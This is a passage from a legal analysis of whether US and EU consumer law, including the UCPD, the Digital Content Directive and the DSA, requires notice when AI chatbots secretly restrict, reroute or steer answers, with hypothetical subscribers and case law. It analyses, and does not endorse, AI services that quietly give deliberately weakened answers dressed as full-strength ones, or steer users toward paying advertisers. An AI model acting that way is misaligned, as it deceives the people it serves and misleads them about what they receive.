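Courts have also limited what a seller must disclose. In *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), the Ninth Circuit required laptop buyers to show that the undisclosed defect was a safety hazard. California's own appeal courts have been more willing to recognise a duty to disclose when a defect affects a product's central function. In *Collins v. eMachines* (2011), the court let buyers sue over an allegedly faulty chip that could corrupt data saved to floppy disks, even though it posed no safety risk.

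The Ninth Circuit took account of these decisions in *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), where a customer sued the chocolate maker for not disclosing child and slave labour in its cocoa supply chain. The court accepted that the labour practices were appalling, but held that Mars had no duty to disclose them on the label, partly because they did not affect the chocolate's basic function.

Under this approach, a claim over silent degradation has a better chance than claims over most other omissions. A chatbot's central function is to answer questions, and an answer the developer has secretly weakened resembles the corrupted file in *Collins*. The company would reply that a limit on a tiny share of requests leaves that function intact for nearly everyone. It would also argue that a deliberate design choice is not a defect, though the distinction probably matters little to a customer with broken code.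 The federal ruling on the iPhone XR's antennas, which allowed claims based on silence alone to proceed, suggests at least some judges would let such a case begin.

The plaintiff must also show that, had the seller disclosed the missing information, she would have been aware of it and behaved differently, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Daniel v. Ford Motor Co.* (2015). A customer who never reads anything about the products she buys may fail this test. It is easier to pass if the company could have put a notice next to the AI's answer.

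### Proving that an answer was weakened

One poor answer is very weak evidence of a hidden restriction, because language models also fail by accident. A user could find a pattern by sending the same request many times, or by comparing the model's results on restricted and unrestricted subjects. But the developer may have an innocent explanation for the pattern, such as weak training on the restricted subject.

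Plaintiffs can usually demand a company's own records only if their case survives a motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint must describe the wrong in some detail, and federal courts require particular detail in claims based on fraud. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a complaint over alleged secret tracking through Google's Gemini assistant, with permission to amend, because the users had not been specific enough about what data Google had accessed. Users who suspect silent degradation face the same problem, because they need the company's records to write an adequate complaint but usually can't demand them until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

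Kahn and Smith had an easier task because Anthropic had announced its weekly limits. Willison (2025) quotes the company's estimate that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. Quartz describes emails, central to Kahn's complaint, in which Anthropic allegedly stated how much weekly usage subscribers could expect on each plan. A plaintiff challenging a hidden restriction would have no such figures unless the developer published them or an employee leaked them.

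### Showing loss

A subscriber can measure her loss by the share of the service she did not receive. This works reasonably well for usage limits. If the $200 plan should have given 20 times Pro's usage and gave only six times, she received 30% of what she paid for and might claim $140 a month, though a court could prefer a different calculation. The same method gives a loss of six cents a month for a restriction on 0.03% of requests.

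The sum is so small because the calculation gives every request the same value. A start-up that loses a month to weakened code has lost much more, but it must prove that the restriction caused the failure. The AI developer could also blame the start-up for not checking the output, which terms like Anthropic's require users to do. That argument might defeat a claim from someone who used an obviously doubtful answer.

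A class could instead claim the difference between what people paid and what they would have paid had they known about the restriction. Economists can estimate this with surveys, without identifying the affected answers. But if most subscribers would not have cared, the estimate will be close to zero, and the few who suffered serious losses may do better by suing on their own.

An injunction requires a risk of future harm, but someone who has discovered the deception may seem unlikely to fall for it again. Tushnet (2026), in *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims*, describes a court that dismissed a headphone buyer's request for an injunction but let her try again. The judge thought she might plausibly argue that, because technology develops quickly, she could wrongly assume a later version had improved. AI subscribers could make this argument more easily, since developers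 release new models every few months.

### Arbitration and business customers

Many companies require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and to give up the right to join a class action. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). These terms are a serious obstacle when each customer has lost a few dollars, because few people will pay a lawyer to recover so little. They do not bind the FTC or a state attorney general, because neither agreed to them.

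A company must first show that the customer accepted its terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge refused to move a privacy case against xAI to Texas. The sign-up and chat screens for xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give conspicuous enough notice of the terms specifying which court would hear disputes. The same argument could defeat an arbitration clause if a company's screens gave similarly poor notice.

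Whether a company can force arbitration is less predictable when its technology is part of a product sold by another company. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Consumers Must Arbitrate Amplitude Data Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the analytics company Amplitude could rely on arbitration agreements that the people suing it had signed only with DoorDash. By contrast, Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration over its dealings with OpenAI. A model's maker may therefore be able to rely on the terms of the business that sells its chatbot, but this is not guaranteed.

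Business customers often have larger losses and better records, so they avoid some of these problems. But they cannot sue under the CLRA, and Missouri's statute limits private suits to purchases made mainly for personal, family or household use. Companies can in principle sue under California's UCL, but an appeal court held in *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007) that a corporate customer could not do so over contracts that did not involve the public or individual consumers.

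The Lanham Act, the federal false advertising statute, lets a company sue when a competitor's false claims cost it sales or damage its reputation. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that a business misled into buying an inferior product cannot sue under the Act, and neither can an ordinary consumer. A laboratory that paid for a secretly weakened model would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation instead. The professional users most likely to encounter and detect a limit on AI research therefore have fewer statutes to rely on than people who use a chatbot for personal purposes.

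## Is a hidden restriction an unfair commercial practice in the EU?

Under American law, a developer is often not liable if it made no promises and its silence did not imply anything. The UCPD is stricter, because Article 7 bans leaving out information that consumers need. Whoever brings the case must still show that the missing information would probably have changed a consumer's decision, which may be difficult when a restriction affects very few requests.

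The directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere, according to the European Commission's proposal to replace it, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An American developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in Italy therefore has to comply.

### How the directive defines an unfair practice

Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unlawful in every case. Articles 6 and 7 ban misleading actions and misleading omissions, Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive practices such as harassment, and Article 5 is a general ban that can cover any other practice. A "commercial practice" includes any act or omission directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Because the definition includes supply, the directive can apply to how a developer runs its chatbot as well as to how it advertises the product.

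A trader commits a *misleading action* under Article 6 by giving false information, or by presenting true information in a way that is likely to deceive. The deception must concern a subject on the article's list, such as the product's main characteristics, the results to expect from using it, the extent of the trader's commitments or the motives for the practice. Anthropic presented its launch post for Fable 5 as covering each new safeguard, but left one out. The post would raise much the same issue under Article 6 as under the American rule on half-truths.

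A *misleading omission* under Article 7 occurs when a trader leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision. Hiding this information, or giving it in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner", also counts. Authorities take into account the medium's limits on space or time, as in a radio advertisement, and the trader's efforts to inform people by other means. A developer with its own website can hardly claim it lacked space for one sentence about a restriction, so disclosure on page 13 of a system card would be a weak defence.

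The case of the tenant whose chatbot would not write to her landlord shows how EU law differs from US law. It was close to a pure omission, which the FTC does not treat as deceptive. Under Article 7, the omission can be misleading even though the developer never said anything about letters, provided the average consumer needed to know about the refusal policy before subscribing. That condition also limits the duty to disclose, since consumers don't need a list of every design choice behind a model.

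#### The average consumer

The directive's recitals describe the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test is not statistical, and national courts and authorities use their own judgement to decide how this consumer would typically react. They can use surveys, but rely on them less than the FTC does when an implied claim is unclear. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Prohibition of unfair commercial practices*, if a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the standard becomes the average member of that group.

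In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Italian bank that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's judgement, but held that offering the two together was not automatically unfair. An authority could use this ruling to argue that a fluent answer stops people from suspecting that a developer has weakened it. The authority would need evidence about the particular chatbot, because the Court did not say that every practice that might exploit a bias is unlawful.

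#### Evidence and national law

Article 12 lets a court or authority require a trader to prove its factual claims, where that is appropriate given the interests involved. If the proof is missing or inadequate, they may treat the claim as false. In an American court, the FTC generally has to prove that the advertiser had no reasonable basis for its claim. Under Article 12, a developer that advertises its best model "at full capability" could have to produce records showing that subscribers received it. The rule is less useful against a developer that made no factual claim.

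The UCPD generally also sets the upper limit on national consumer protection in its field. Unlike American states, EU countries usually can't ban a practice outright to protect consumers' economic interests unless Annex I lists it. If France wanted to outlaw every hidden AI restriction regardless of the circumstances, it would probably need EU legislation or a different legal basis.

### Which decisions count

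A practice is misleading only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision that she would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions cover whether and how to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or exercise contractual rights over it, and they include decisions not to act.

The Court of Justice read "transactional decision" broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). An Italian supermarket promotion offered a laptop at an attractive price, but a customer who went to the shop found it unavailable. The Court held that the term also covers decisions directly related to buying, such as the decision to enter the shop. A developer's launch post could therefore be unlawful if it misled someone into starting a free trial, even if she discovered the restriction before paying.

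In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a customer who wanted to leave a Hungarian cable company asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong date, and he had to pay extra because he timed his cancellation by it. The Court held that a single wrong answer to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not mean to mislead him and he could have found the right date himself.

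Under this ruling, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it weakened only a handful of answers or that a diligent user could have read the system card. The ruling does not make every hallucination a breach. The cable company's mistake was about its own service, whereas a chatbot's wrong date for a battle is not a false statement about the product. If a subscriber asks whether the service ever deliberately limits its answers, and the company's support staff wrongly tell her that it does not, her case looks much more like the Hungarian one.

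Under the directive's recitals, the general ban also covers practices that follow the conclusion of a contract or take place "during its execution". A subscriber takes a transactional decision when she renews, cancels, buys extra usage or demands a refund. A developer that weakens a model in the third month of a subscription can affect all of these decisions.

It is less clear whether relying on an answer counts as a transactional decision. The pesticide student's decision to go into the laboratory, for example, was not a decision about the chatbot. The FTC's concept of materiality is wider because it covers how a customer uses a product, as in the Volkswagen oil filter case. Under EU law, the student would have to argue that, with a notice, she would have cancelled the service or stopped using it for chemistry. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*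 (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new proposal would expressly make continued use of a service a transactional decision. The paper describes this as consolidating an interpretation that has emerged under the existing directive, so she may already be able to rely on it.

### Search rankings and paid placement

A 2019 amendment added two rules for traders who let consumers search for products from different sellers. Article 7(4a) makes the main ranking parameters and their relative importance material information, which the trader must describe in general terms somewhere directly and easily accessible from the results page. Annex I bans showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher position. Because this ban is in Annex I, an authority does not have to prove that the payment changed anyone's decision.

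The directive's wording is broad enough to cover some AI recommendations. A search can start from "a keyword, phrase or other input", which describes a chatbot prompt fairly well. The directive also defines ranking as relative prominence, whatever technology produces it. If a user asks for the best washing machine under €500 and receives a list of four, the order of the list is probably a ranking.

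A developer could object that a conversation is not a search, particularly if the chatbot mentions a product while answering a question about something else. The developer could also argue that a single recommendation has no order. This second objection is weak because a product that appears alone is more prominent than those the chatbot left out, but no Court of Justice ruling appears to settle the point.

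Article 7(4a) exempts online search engines, because a separate EU regulation on platforms already requires them to explain their rankings. The ban on undisclosed payments has no such exemption. Whether a chatbot counts as a search engine may depend on the user's settings. In its DeepSeek case, Italy's AGCM noted that the chatbot replies from its existing dataset when its search function is off, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

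Developers may also struggle to comply. A price comparison site can list its parameters, but the maker of a language model may not know why the model named one washing machine before another. However, under the recitals to the amendment, traders need only give a general description and don't have to reveal how their algorithms work in detail, and a developer can disclose an instruction in a system prompt to favour a sponsor.

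### An individual subscriber's case

#### Silent degradation

Suppose a man in Lyon pays €20 a month for a chatbot and trains a small language model as a hobby. The chatbot's developer has a safeguard against rivals building frontier models. The safeguard wrongly classifies him as a rival, so the chatbot gives him worse code without telling him. The developer mentioned the safeguard only in a long technical document.

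His best argument is under Article 7. He needed to know that the service would sometimes hold back, because he was paying for help with this kind of work. The company hid that information where the average subscriber would not look, and he went on paying for months when he might have switched to a competitor. If the company advertised the service for programming, he can also rely on Article 6, which covers misleading claims about the results to expect from a product.

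The developer would reply that the average subscriber writes emails and plans holidays, and it would be right that such a person would not cancel over a limit on 0.03% of requests. The hobbyist needs to show that the developer aimed its marketing at people who program or build models, so that the standard is the average member of that group. If the developer advertised only a general assistant, an authority could easily decide against him, even though the developer deliberately gave him bad code.

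It is easier to show that a hidden restriction is unfair when it covers a subject that many subscribers ask about, such as medicines or tax. If the restriction is very narrow, the requirement that hiding it change a consumer's decision may protect the developer about as well as the American rule on pure omissions does.

#### Silent routing

A company gives false information about a main characteristic of its service if it displays one model's name while another model answers. Article 6 covers this directly, so an authority would not need to consider what the company left out. The subscriber's decision to pay extra for the better model is clearly a transactional decision.

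The company has a much better defence if it sold an "automatic" mode that chooses a model for each request, because the average consumer would then expect some variation and might not care which model wrote a recipe. But if the company routes requests by subject rather than difficulty, the consumer may still lack information she needs. A subscriber who assumes that hard questions go to the best model would be surprised to learn that all medical questions go to a smaller one.

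The company would not have a defence if the substitute model gave a good answer, because people who paid more for the named model probably relied on the name when they bought it.

#### Hidden steering

The woman who asked her chatbot for a savings account, and was shown a preference for a bank that had paid the chatbot's developer, has the strongest case of the three. If her question counts as a search, the failure to disclose the payment breaks the rule in Annex I and nothing more needs proving. If it doesn't, she may still rely on Article 7, which requires a trader to identify the commercial intent of a practice when this is not already apparent from the context. Choosing a savings account is plainly a transactional decision.

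The developer could argue that everybody knows advertising pays for free services. This defence may help a little if the chatbot is free and clearly marks its other advertisements. It doesn't help if the chatbot is a paid adviser, or if the recommendation is written in the same style as every other answer.

Political steering is much harder to challenge under the UCPD. An instruction to favour a party's view of immigration has no commercial intent in the usual sense, and how someone votes is not a transactional decision. A subscriber would have to argue that she bought or kept the service because she believed it was neutral. A public promise of objectivity like OpenAI's would support that argument, because Article 6 covers false impressions about a trader's commitments. The FTC's July draft concentrates on ideological steering, to which the UCPD is least suited.

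### Could a safety purpose satisfy professional diligence?

The general ban in Article 5 covers a practice that is both contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive defines professional diligence as the special skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. A developer might argue that a careful company would keep a safeguard against weapons research confidential.

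A developer can't defend a practice by showing that it acted diligently if the practice is already misleading under Article 6 or 7. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were exclusively its own for particular dates. The hotels had guaranteed this in their contracts and then breached the guarantee, so the agency had arguably done all it should. The Court of Justice held that the false statement was still unfair, without any separate inquiry into diligence. A developer that says something false about its restrictions therefore can't use its good intentions as a defence, and the same is true under Section 5.

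A safety purpose is more relevant to what consumers need to know. Article 7 has no exception for secrets, but a developer can reasonably argue that the average consumer does not need to know how a restriction works to decide whether to subscribe, as long as she knows which subjects it covers. It is much harder to argue that she does not need to be told which subjects are restricted.

The outcome might depend on professional diligence if the developer has prominently disclosed its policy of weakening some answers but does not tell subscribers when it weakens a particular one. The developer has made no false statement, and subscribers knew about the restriction when they signed up. It could compare itself with a bank that does not tell customers which transactions trigger its fraud checks. But a bank that stops a payment does not pretend to have made it, whereas the developer gives the subscriber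 a weakened answer that looks like the product she paid for.

An authority would probably ask whether a visible refusal would have worked as well, how many harmless requests the safeguard caught and what the company did for the people who made them. The AGCM took a similar approach when it faulted Apple for slowing customers' phones instead of letting them choose. A developer with good test results might satisfy the authority. Anthropic would find this difficult with Fable 5 because it replaced the hidden limit with a visible one so soon.

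### Business users

The directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside her trade, business, craft or profession. This excludes the start-up that trains its own model, the importer who relies on a translation app, and a freelance programmer who uses a chatbot only for paid work. The pesticide student is probably a consumer if she pays for the subscription for her own studies, but this is less clear if a university employs her to do the research.

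Like California's consumer statute, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects only consumers, which excludes many of the people most likely to run into a limit on AI research. Member states can go further, and Italy extends its rules on unfair practices to the smallest businesses. A separate EU directive protects traders from misleading advertising, but it covers only advertising and has no equivalent of Article 7, the rule on misleading omissions.

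### The Italian cases on AI chatbots

The AGCM has investigated three chatbot providers under the Italian version of these rules. It investigated DeepSeek first, and about three months later it opened a case against the Turkish company Scaleup. Scaleup sells NOVA AI, a chatbot built on other companies' technology, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. The third case was against Mistral, the French developer of Le Chat.

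All three cases concerned warnings about hallucinations. On 30 April 2026 the AGCM announced that it had closed the cases after the companies offered commitments, without finding that any of them had broken the law. It imposed no fines, but the commitments are binding, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) explains. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk a fine.

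The warnings the authority accepted are more prominent than most AI disclosures. GRC Report's *Italy Presses AI Firms to Put “Hallucination” Risks Front & Center* describes permanent notices in Italian directly beneath the chat window that link to fuller explanations, and further warnings before people register or pay. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations.

An authority that expects a permanent notice about accidental errors would have little reason to let a provider disclose deliberate ones only in a paragraph of a technical document. This is only an inference from settlements, though. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that the DeepSeek decision does not directly impose obligations on other providers.

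Of the three cases, NOVA AI is the closest to silent routing, because the company selling the service did not make the models it used. The AGCM closed the case without deciding whether such a seller must tell users which model wrote a particular answer.

In its DeepSeek decision, the AGCM also considered whether consumer law applies at all. It held that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, leaves consumer protection intact, and that Italian law makes the AGCM solely responsible for enforcing the rules on unfair practices. Hogan Lovells notes that Italy's communications authority disagrees with the AGCM about how far the Digital Services Act covers AI services. A developer might use that disagreement to contest jurisdiction, as AT&T did for years in the United States.

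### Fines and collective actions

European authorities can generally fine a company for its first unfair practice, whereas the FTC usually can't fine a company until it violates an order. EU law leaves the size of ordinary fines largely to each country. Italy has raised its maximum to €10 million since it fined Apple.

Higher limits apply when several national authorities act together in a large cross-border case. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the maximum fine in each country must then be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. For a developer that earns €300 million a year in those countries, 4% is €12 million. The Commission has proposed a 6% ceiling for its own fines, which would be €480 million if the same company earned €8 billion worldwide.

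Fines go to the state, but since the 2019 amendment, consumers harmed by an unfair practice must have access to remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or termination of the contract. Few people will sue over part of a €20 subscription, so collective actions matter more in practice.

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue on behalf of many people for breaches of the UCPD. To get an injunction, the organisation does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the trader was negligent. It can also claim compensation or refunds. Each country decides whether its residents are included in such a claim automatically or have to sign up, but consumers who live in another country always have to sign up.

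These actions could ease the problem of proof that stops many American plaintiffs. Once the organisation has produced the evidence reasonably available to it, the court can order the company to disclose more, subject to national procedure and rules on confidentiality. For example, an organisation could run the same requests through hundreds of accounts, show that answers on one subject are consistently worse, and ask for the safeguard's records. It would still need enough evidence to make a hidden restriction plausible, and the money to bring the case.

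### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act was still a proposal in early December 2026, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by researchers, includes a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

Most of the arguments about hidden restrictions under Articles 5 to 7 would also apply under the new act. A new Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That should cover a screen that names the wrong model. A weakened answer is less obviously part of an "interface", although a regulator could argue that in a chatbot the conversation is the interface.

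Article 26, on software that can conclude contracts for consumers, comes closest to a new rule on hidden steering. If the provider of such an AI agent is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this applies even if the consumer has told the agent to buy things without asking. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission cites, sees the disclosure duty as a way to keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

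This is instance-level notice, required by law at the moment when the conflict matters, but it would cover few of the restrictions discussed here. The definition excludes chatbots that recommend products but cannot buy them. It also excludes financial services, so the rule would not protect the woman looking for a savings account.

The proposal's other provision on AI behaviour, Article 17, treats certain AI interactions as potentially addictive features, alongside autoplay and endless scrolling. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. Her criticism applies more strongly to hidden restrictions, because users cannot switch off a feature they do not know about. The proposal appears to contain no specific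 duty to tell users that a safeguard has weakened an answer or sent their request to another model, so those cases would still depend on its general rules.

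## Which other EU rules require notice of a restriction?

The UCPD bans a misleading practice only if it would probably change a consumer's decision. Several other EU laws require notice without that condition. A paying subscriber would probably benefit most from a 2019 contract law, because it covers the quality of the service itself.

### The Digital Content Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, gives consumers remedies when a digital service does not meet required standards. It also covers free services if the trader uses the customer's personal data for more than running the service or obeying the law. A free chatbot whose developer trains new models on users' conversations would probably qualify.

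The directive does not mention AI. Jacquemin (2023), in *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content*, concludes that AI systems should normally fall within it, and gives ChatGPT as an example of a product where the customer contracts for the AI itself. He also notes that the directive excludes healthcare and financial services, where other rules may protect consumers less well. This exclusion may apply to a dedicated AI investment adviser, but probably not to a general chatbot that answers a question about savings accounts.

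Article 7 requires a service to match its contract. Article 8 also requires it to be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and to have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Article 8 therefore protects customers whose contracts promise very little.

Public statements, including those made by companies further up the supply chain, count towards what a consumer can expect. A small firm that sells a chatbot built on Claude might therefore be responsible for Anthropic's advertising of the model. A trader can avoid responsibility for a statement by correcting it before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made. The text on page 13 of the Fable 5 system card is unlikely to count as a comparable correction of Anthropic's launch post.

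Article 8 requires only that a service have the qualities that are normal among similar products, so not every restriction breaches it. Most chatbots refuse to help with nerve agents, so refusing is normal, though pretending to help probably isn't. But the standard has a weak point. If most developers secretly weakened their answers on some subject, full-strength answers would no longer be normal, even if subscribers believed they were.

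#### Specific notice and separate acceptance

Article 8(5) allows a trader to sell a service that falls below the normal standard if the trader specifically tells the consumer, when she signs up, that a particular characteristic departs from the standard, and she accepts this "expressly and separately". The recitals give ticking a box as an example of such acceptance.

A clause in the terms of service would not be enough, because accepting the terms as a whole is not separate acceptance. A general warning that "we may limit some answers for safety" would probably fail too, because it does not identify a particular characteristic. A developer could meet this very demanding standard with a policy-level notice, such as a tick box beside the words "This service gives weaker help with building AI models and does not tell you when".

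#### A subscription that gets worse

Suppose the hobbyist in Lyon, who pays €20 a month and trains small language models, gets good service for two months. In the third month, the developer adds a safeguard that quietly weakens his code.

Article 19 lets a trader change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard, but even a small change must meet certain conditions. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the trader must tell the consumer clearly about the change. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the trader must also give notice reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then leave free of charge within 30 days, unless the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost.

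A developer that says nothing fails this test, even if the hobbyist would have kept his subscription. Article 19 is probably the closest thing in EU law to a ban on secretly weakening a service during a contract.

The developer might answer that the safeguard was necessary to keep the service up to the standard in Article 8, which takes existing law into account. Article 19 would then not apply, but Article 8(2) also requires traders to inform consumers of necessary updates. A better defence is that developers adjust their models constantly, and a message about every adjustment would be useless. A court might well accept this for routine tuning, but it would be less likely to accept it for a safeguard built to make certain answers worse.

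The hobbyist could ask the developer to restore the service. If it refused, he could claim a price reduction in proportion to the lost value. For example, if the service was worth a quarter less to a customer like him for four months, he would get back €20. He could also end the contract, unless the developer proved that the shortfall was minor. The developer might be able to prove this, since the limit affected only 0.03% of all requests.

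The rules on evidence help the subscriber somewhat. He must first show that the service fell short, which is difficult because language models also make unintended errors. He does not then have to prove when the fault arose. The developer must prove that the service met the standard during the subscription, and its best evidence would be its own records.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 and says it announced the change in a pop-up and a changelog. The pop-up might count as clear notice. But if the change harmed subscribers more than slightly, European consumers were also entitled to an advance message addressed to them personally, and a public changelog does not meet that requirement.

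A company cannot use its terms to exclude these rights, and national law must let bodies such as consumer organisations or public authorities enforce them. The directive covers only consumers, although member states may extend it to start-ups and other small businesses. No court appears to have applied it to a hidden AI restriction.

### Terms that let a provider change anything

A developer that relies on a clause allowing it to change or limit its service at any time risks having the clause found unfair under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes any that lets a supplier alter a service's characteristics without a valid reason.

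The list is only a guide, and a court must still assess the clause. Courts generally do not review a plainly worded description of the main thing being sold. A developer that tells customers its chatbot gives limited help with weapons is therefore in a much safer position than one that reserves the right to limit anything.

A court may read a company's power to change its service narrowly, as it did in a dispute over Amazon's Prime Video. In January 2024 Amazon emailed German subscribers to say that films would soon come with advertisements unless they paid an extra €2.99 a month. On 16 December 2025 a Munich court ruled that Amazon needed customers' consent for this change, as Schmitz-Berndt (2026) reports in *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent*. The email was also misleading because it implied that no consent was necessary. According to Brussels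 Signal (2025), Amazon's terms let it change which films and series it offered, but not whether they came with advertisements.

By the same reasoning, a clause that lets a developer replace or improve its models might not let it deliberately make a model worse. The analogy is limited because the Munich court relied on German contract and unfair competition law, and because freedom from advertising was an essential part of what Amazon sold. Amazon said it would review the judgment.

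A right to cancel may not make a broad clause valid either. MTR Legal's *Price adjustment clause for Amazon Prime membership fees not valid* describes a Düsseldorf appeal court's decision against a term that let Amazon raise its fees but did not specify the reasons well enough, even though customers who disagreed had a special right to terminate. That right would be even less useful to someone who did not know the service had changed.

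The unfair terms rules do not themselves require a developer to give notice when it restricts an answer. They mainly stop the developer from arguing that the customer agreed to whatever the developer chose to do.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find information supplied by others. Intermediaries include internet providers, hosting services, search engines and online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot does not fit this category well because it writes its own answers. Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), in a thesis on EU digital law, observes that systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude challenge the traditional distinction between intermediaries and content creators.

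#### ChatGPT's status in late 2026

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission designated no other chatbot in the same round.

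*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation was based on 159.1 million users, a figure that counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Whether the DSA covers the rest of the product remains unsettled.

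The difference could matter a good deal for hidden steering. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, which should now fall under the DSA. A conversation about whom to vote for may not, although the user could be steered at least as easily there.

#### Describing restrictions in the terms

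Article 14 requires every intermediary to describe in its terms any restrictions on the use of its service that concern information supplied by users, and the tools it uses to moderate that information, including algorithms. The description must be clear and easy to find.

Because a prompt is information supplied by a user, it can reasonably be argued that Article 14 requires the developer of a search chatbot to state in its terms any rule against certain prompts. The developer could then no longer keep a refusal policy undisclosed. It could reply that Article 14 covers moderation of what users post, not limits on what the model writes. Even under the broader reading, the developer would have to disclose the policy and describe its tools in general terms, but would not have to add a message to each affected answer.

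#### Reasons for each restriction

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires notice of each individual restriction. A hosting service that restricts a user's content or account because it thinks the content is illegal or breaks its terms must give that user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts and rule the service relied on, any use of automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

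The leading case concerns Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at Leiden who wrote a newspaper article arguing that proposed EU legislation on child abuse was a form of mass surveillance. He posted about the article on X in October 2023. Other users soon told him that they could not find him there, according to Leiden University (2025). X had "shadow banned" him, making his account harder to find without telling him.

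In a letter of January 2024, X confirmed that Mekić's post had triggered a temporary restriction on his whole account. X had since decided that the post broke none of its rules, according to the translation of the judgment published by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024). The post was a false positive, and Mekić learned of the restriction only because other people could see its effects, which they cannot do when a chatbot silently gives a user a degraded answer.

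On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17 and awarded Mekić damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning under the article and the first award of damages under the DSA. X had also relied on a term that let it limit access to its paid service, but the court treated that term as unfair under the 1993 directive.

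In a separate ruling that month, the court ordered X to give Mekić access to information about how it had processed his personal data, backed by a penalty payment of €4,000. Pinsent Masons reports that the court later upheld penalty payments against the company. The data access ruling may be more useful to chatbot users, because data protection law applies to AI developers whether or not they are intermediaries. A subscriber could request the records her account has generated, which might include a note that a safeguard had flagged her conversation, though she would first need some reason to ask.

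Article 17 would rarely help her. It applies to hosting services, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. It also protects content that users supply rather than what the service writes for them. She could argue that the developer suspended part of the service because of her prompt when it weakened its answers, but no court appears to have accepted this. The article fits better where a chatbot company runs a public gallery of user-made bots. If the company made one of them harder to find for breaking its rules, without saying so, the bot's maker could demand reasons.

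Techdirt criticises the Mekić ruling for effectively outlawing secret restrictions on malicious users, who would learn from the notice that the platform had caught them. Article 17 partly addresses this objection by exempting deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam, but it has no general exemption for other abusers. A developer with a hidden safeguard would have the same objection if Article 17 ever covered its chatbot.

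#### Recommender systems

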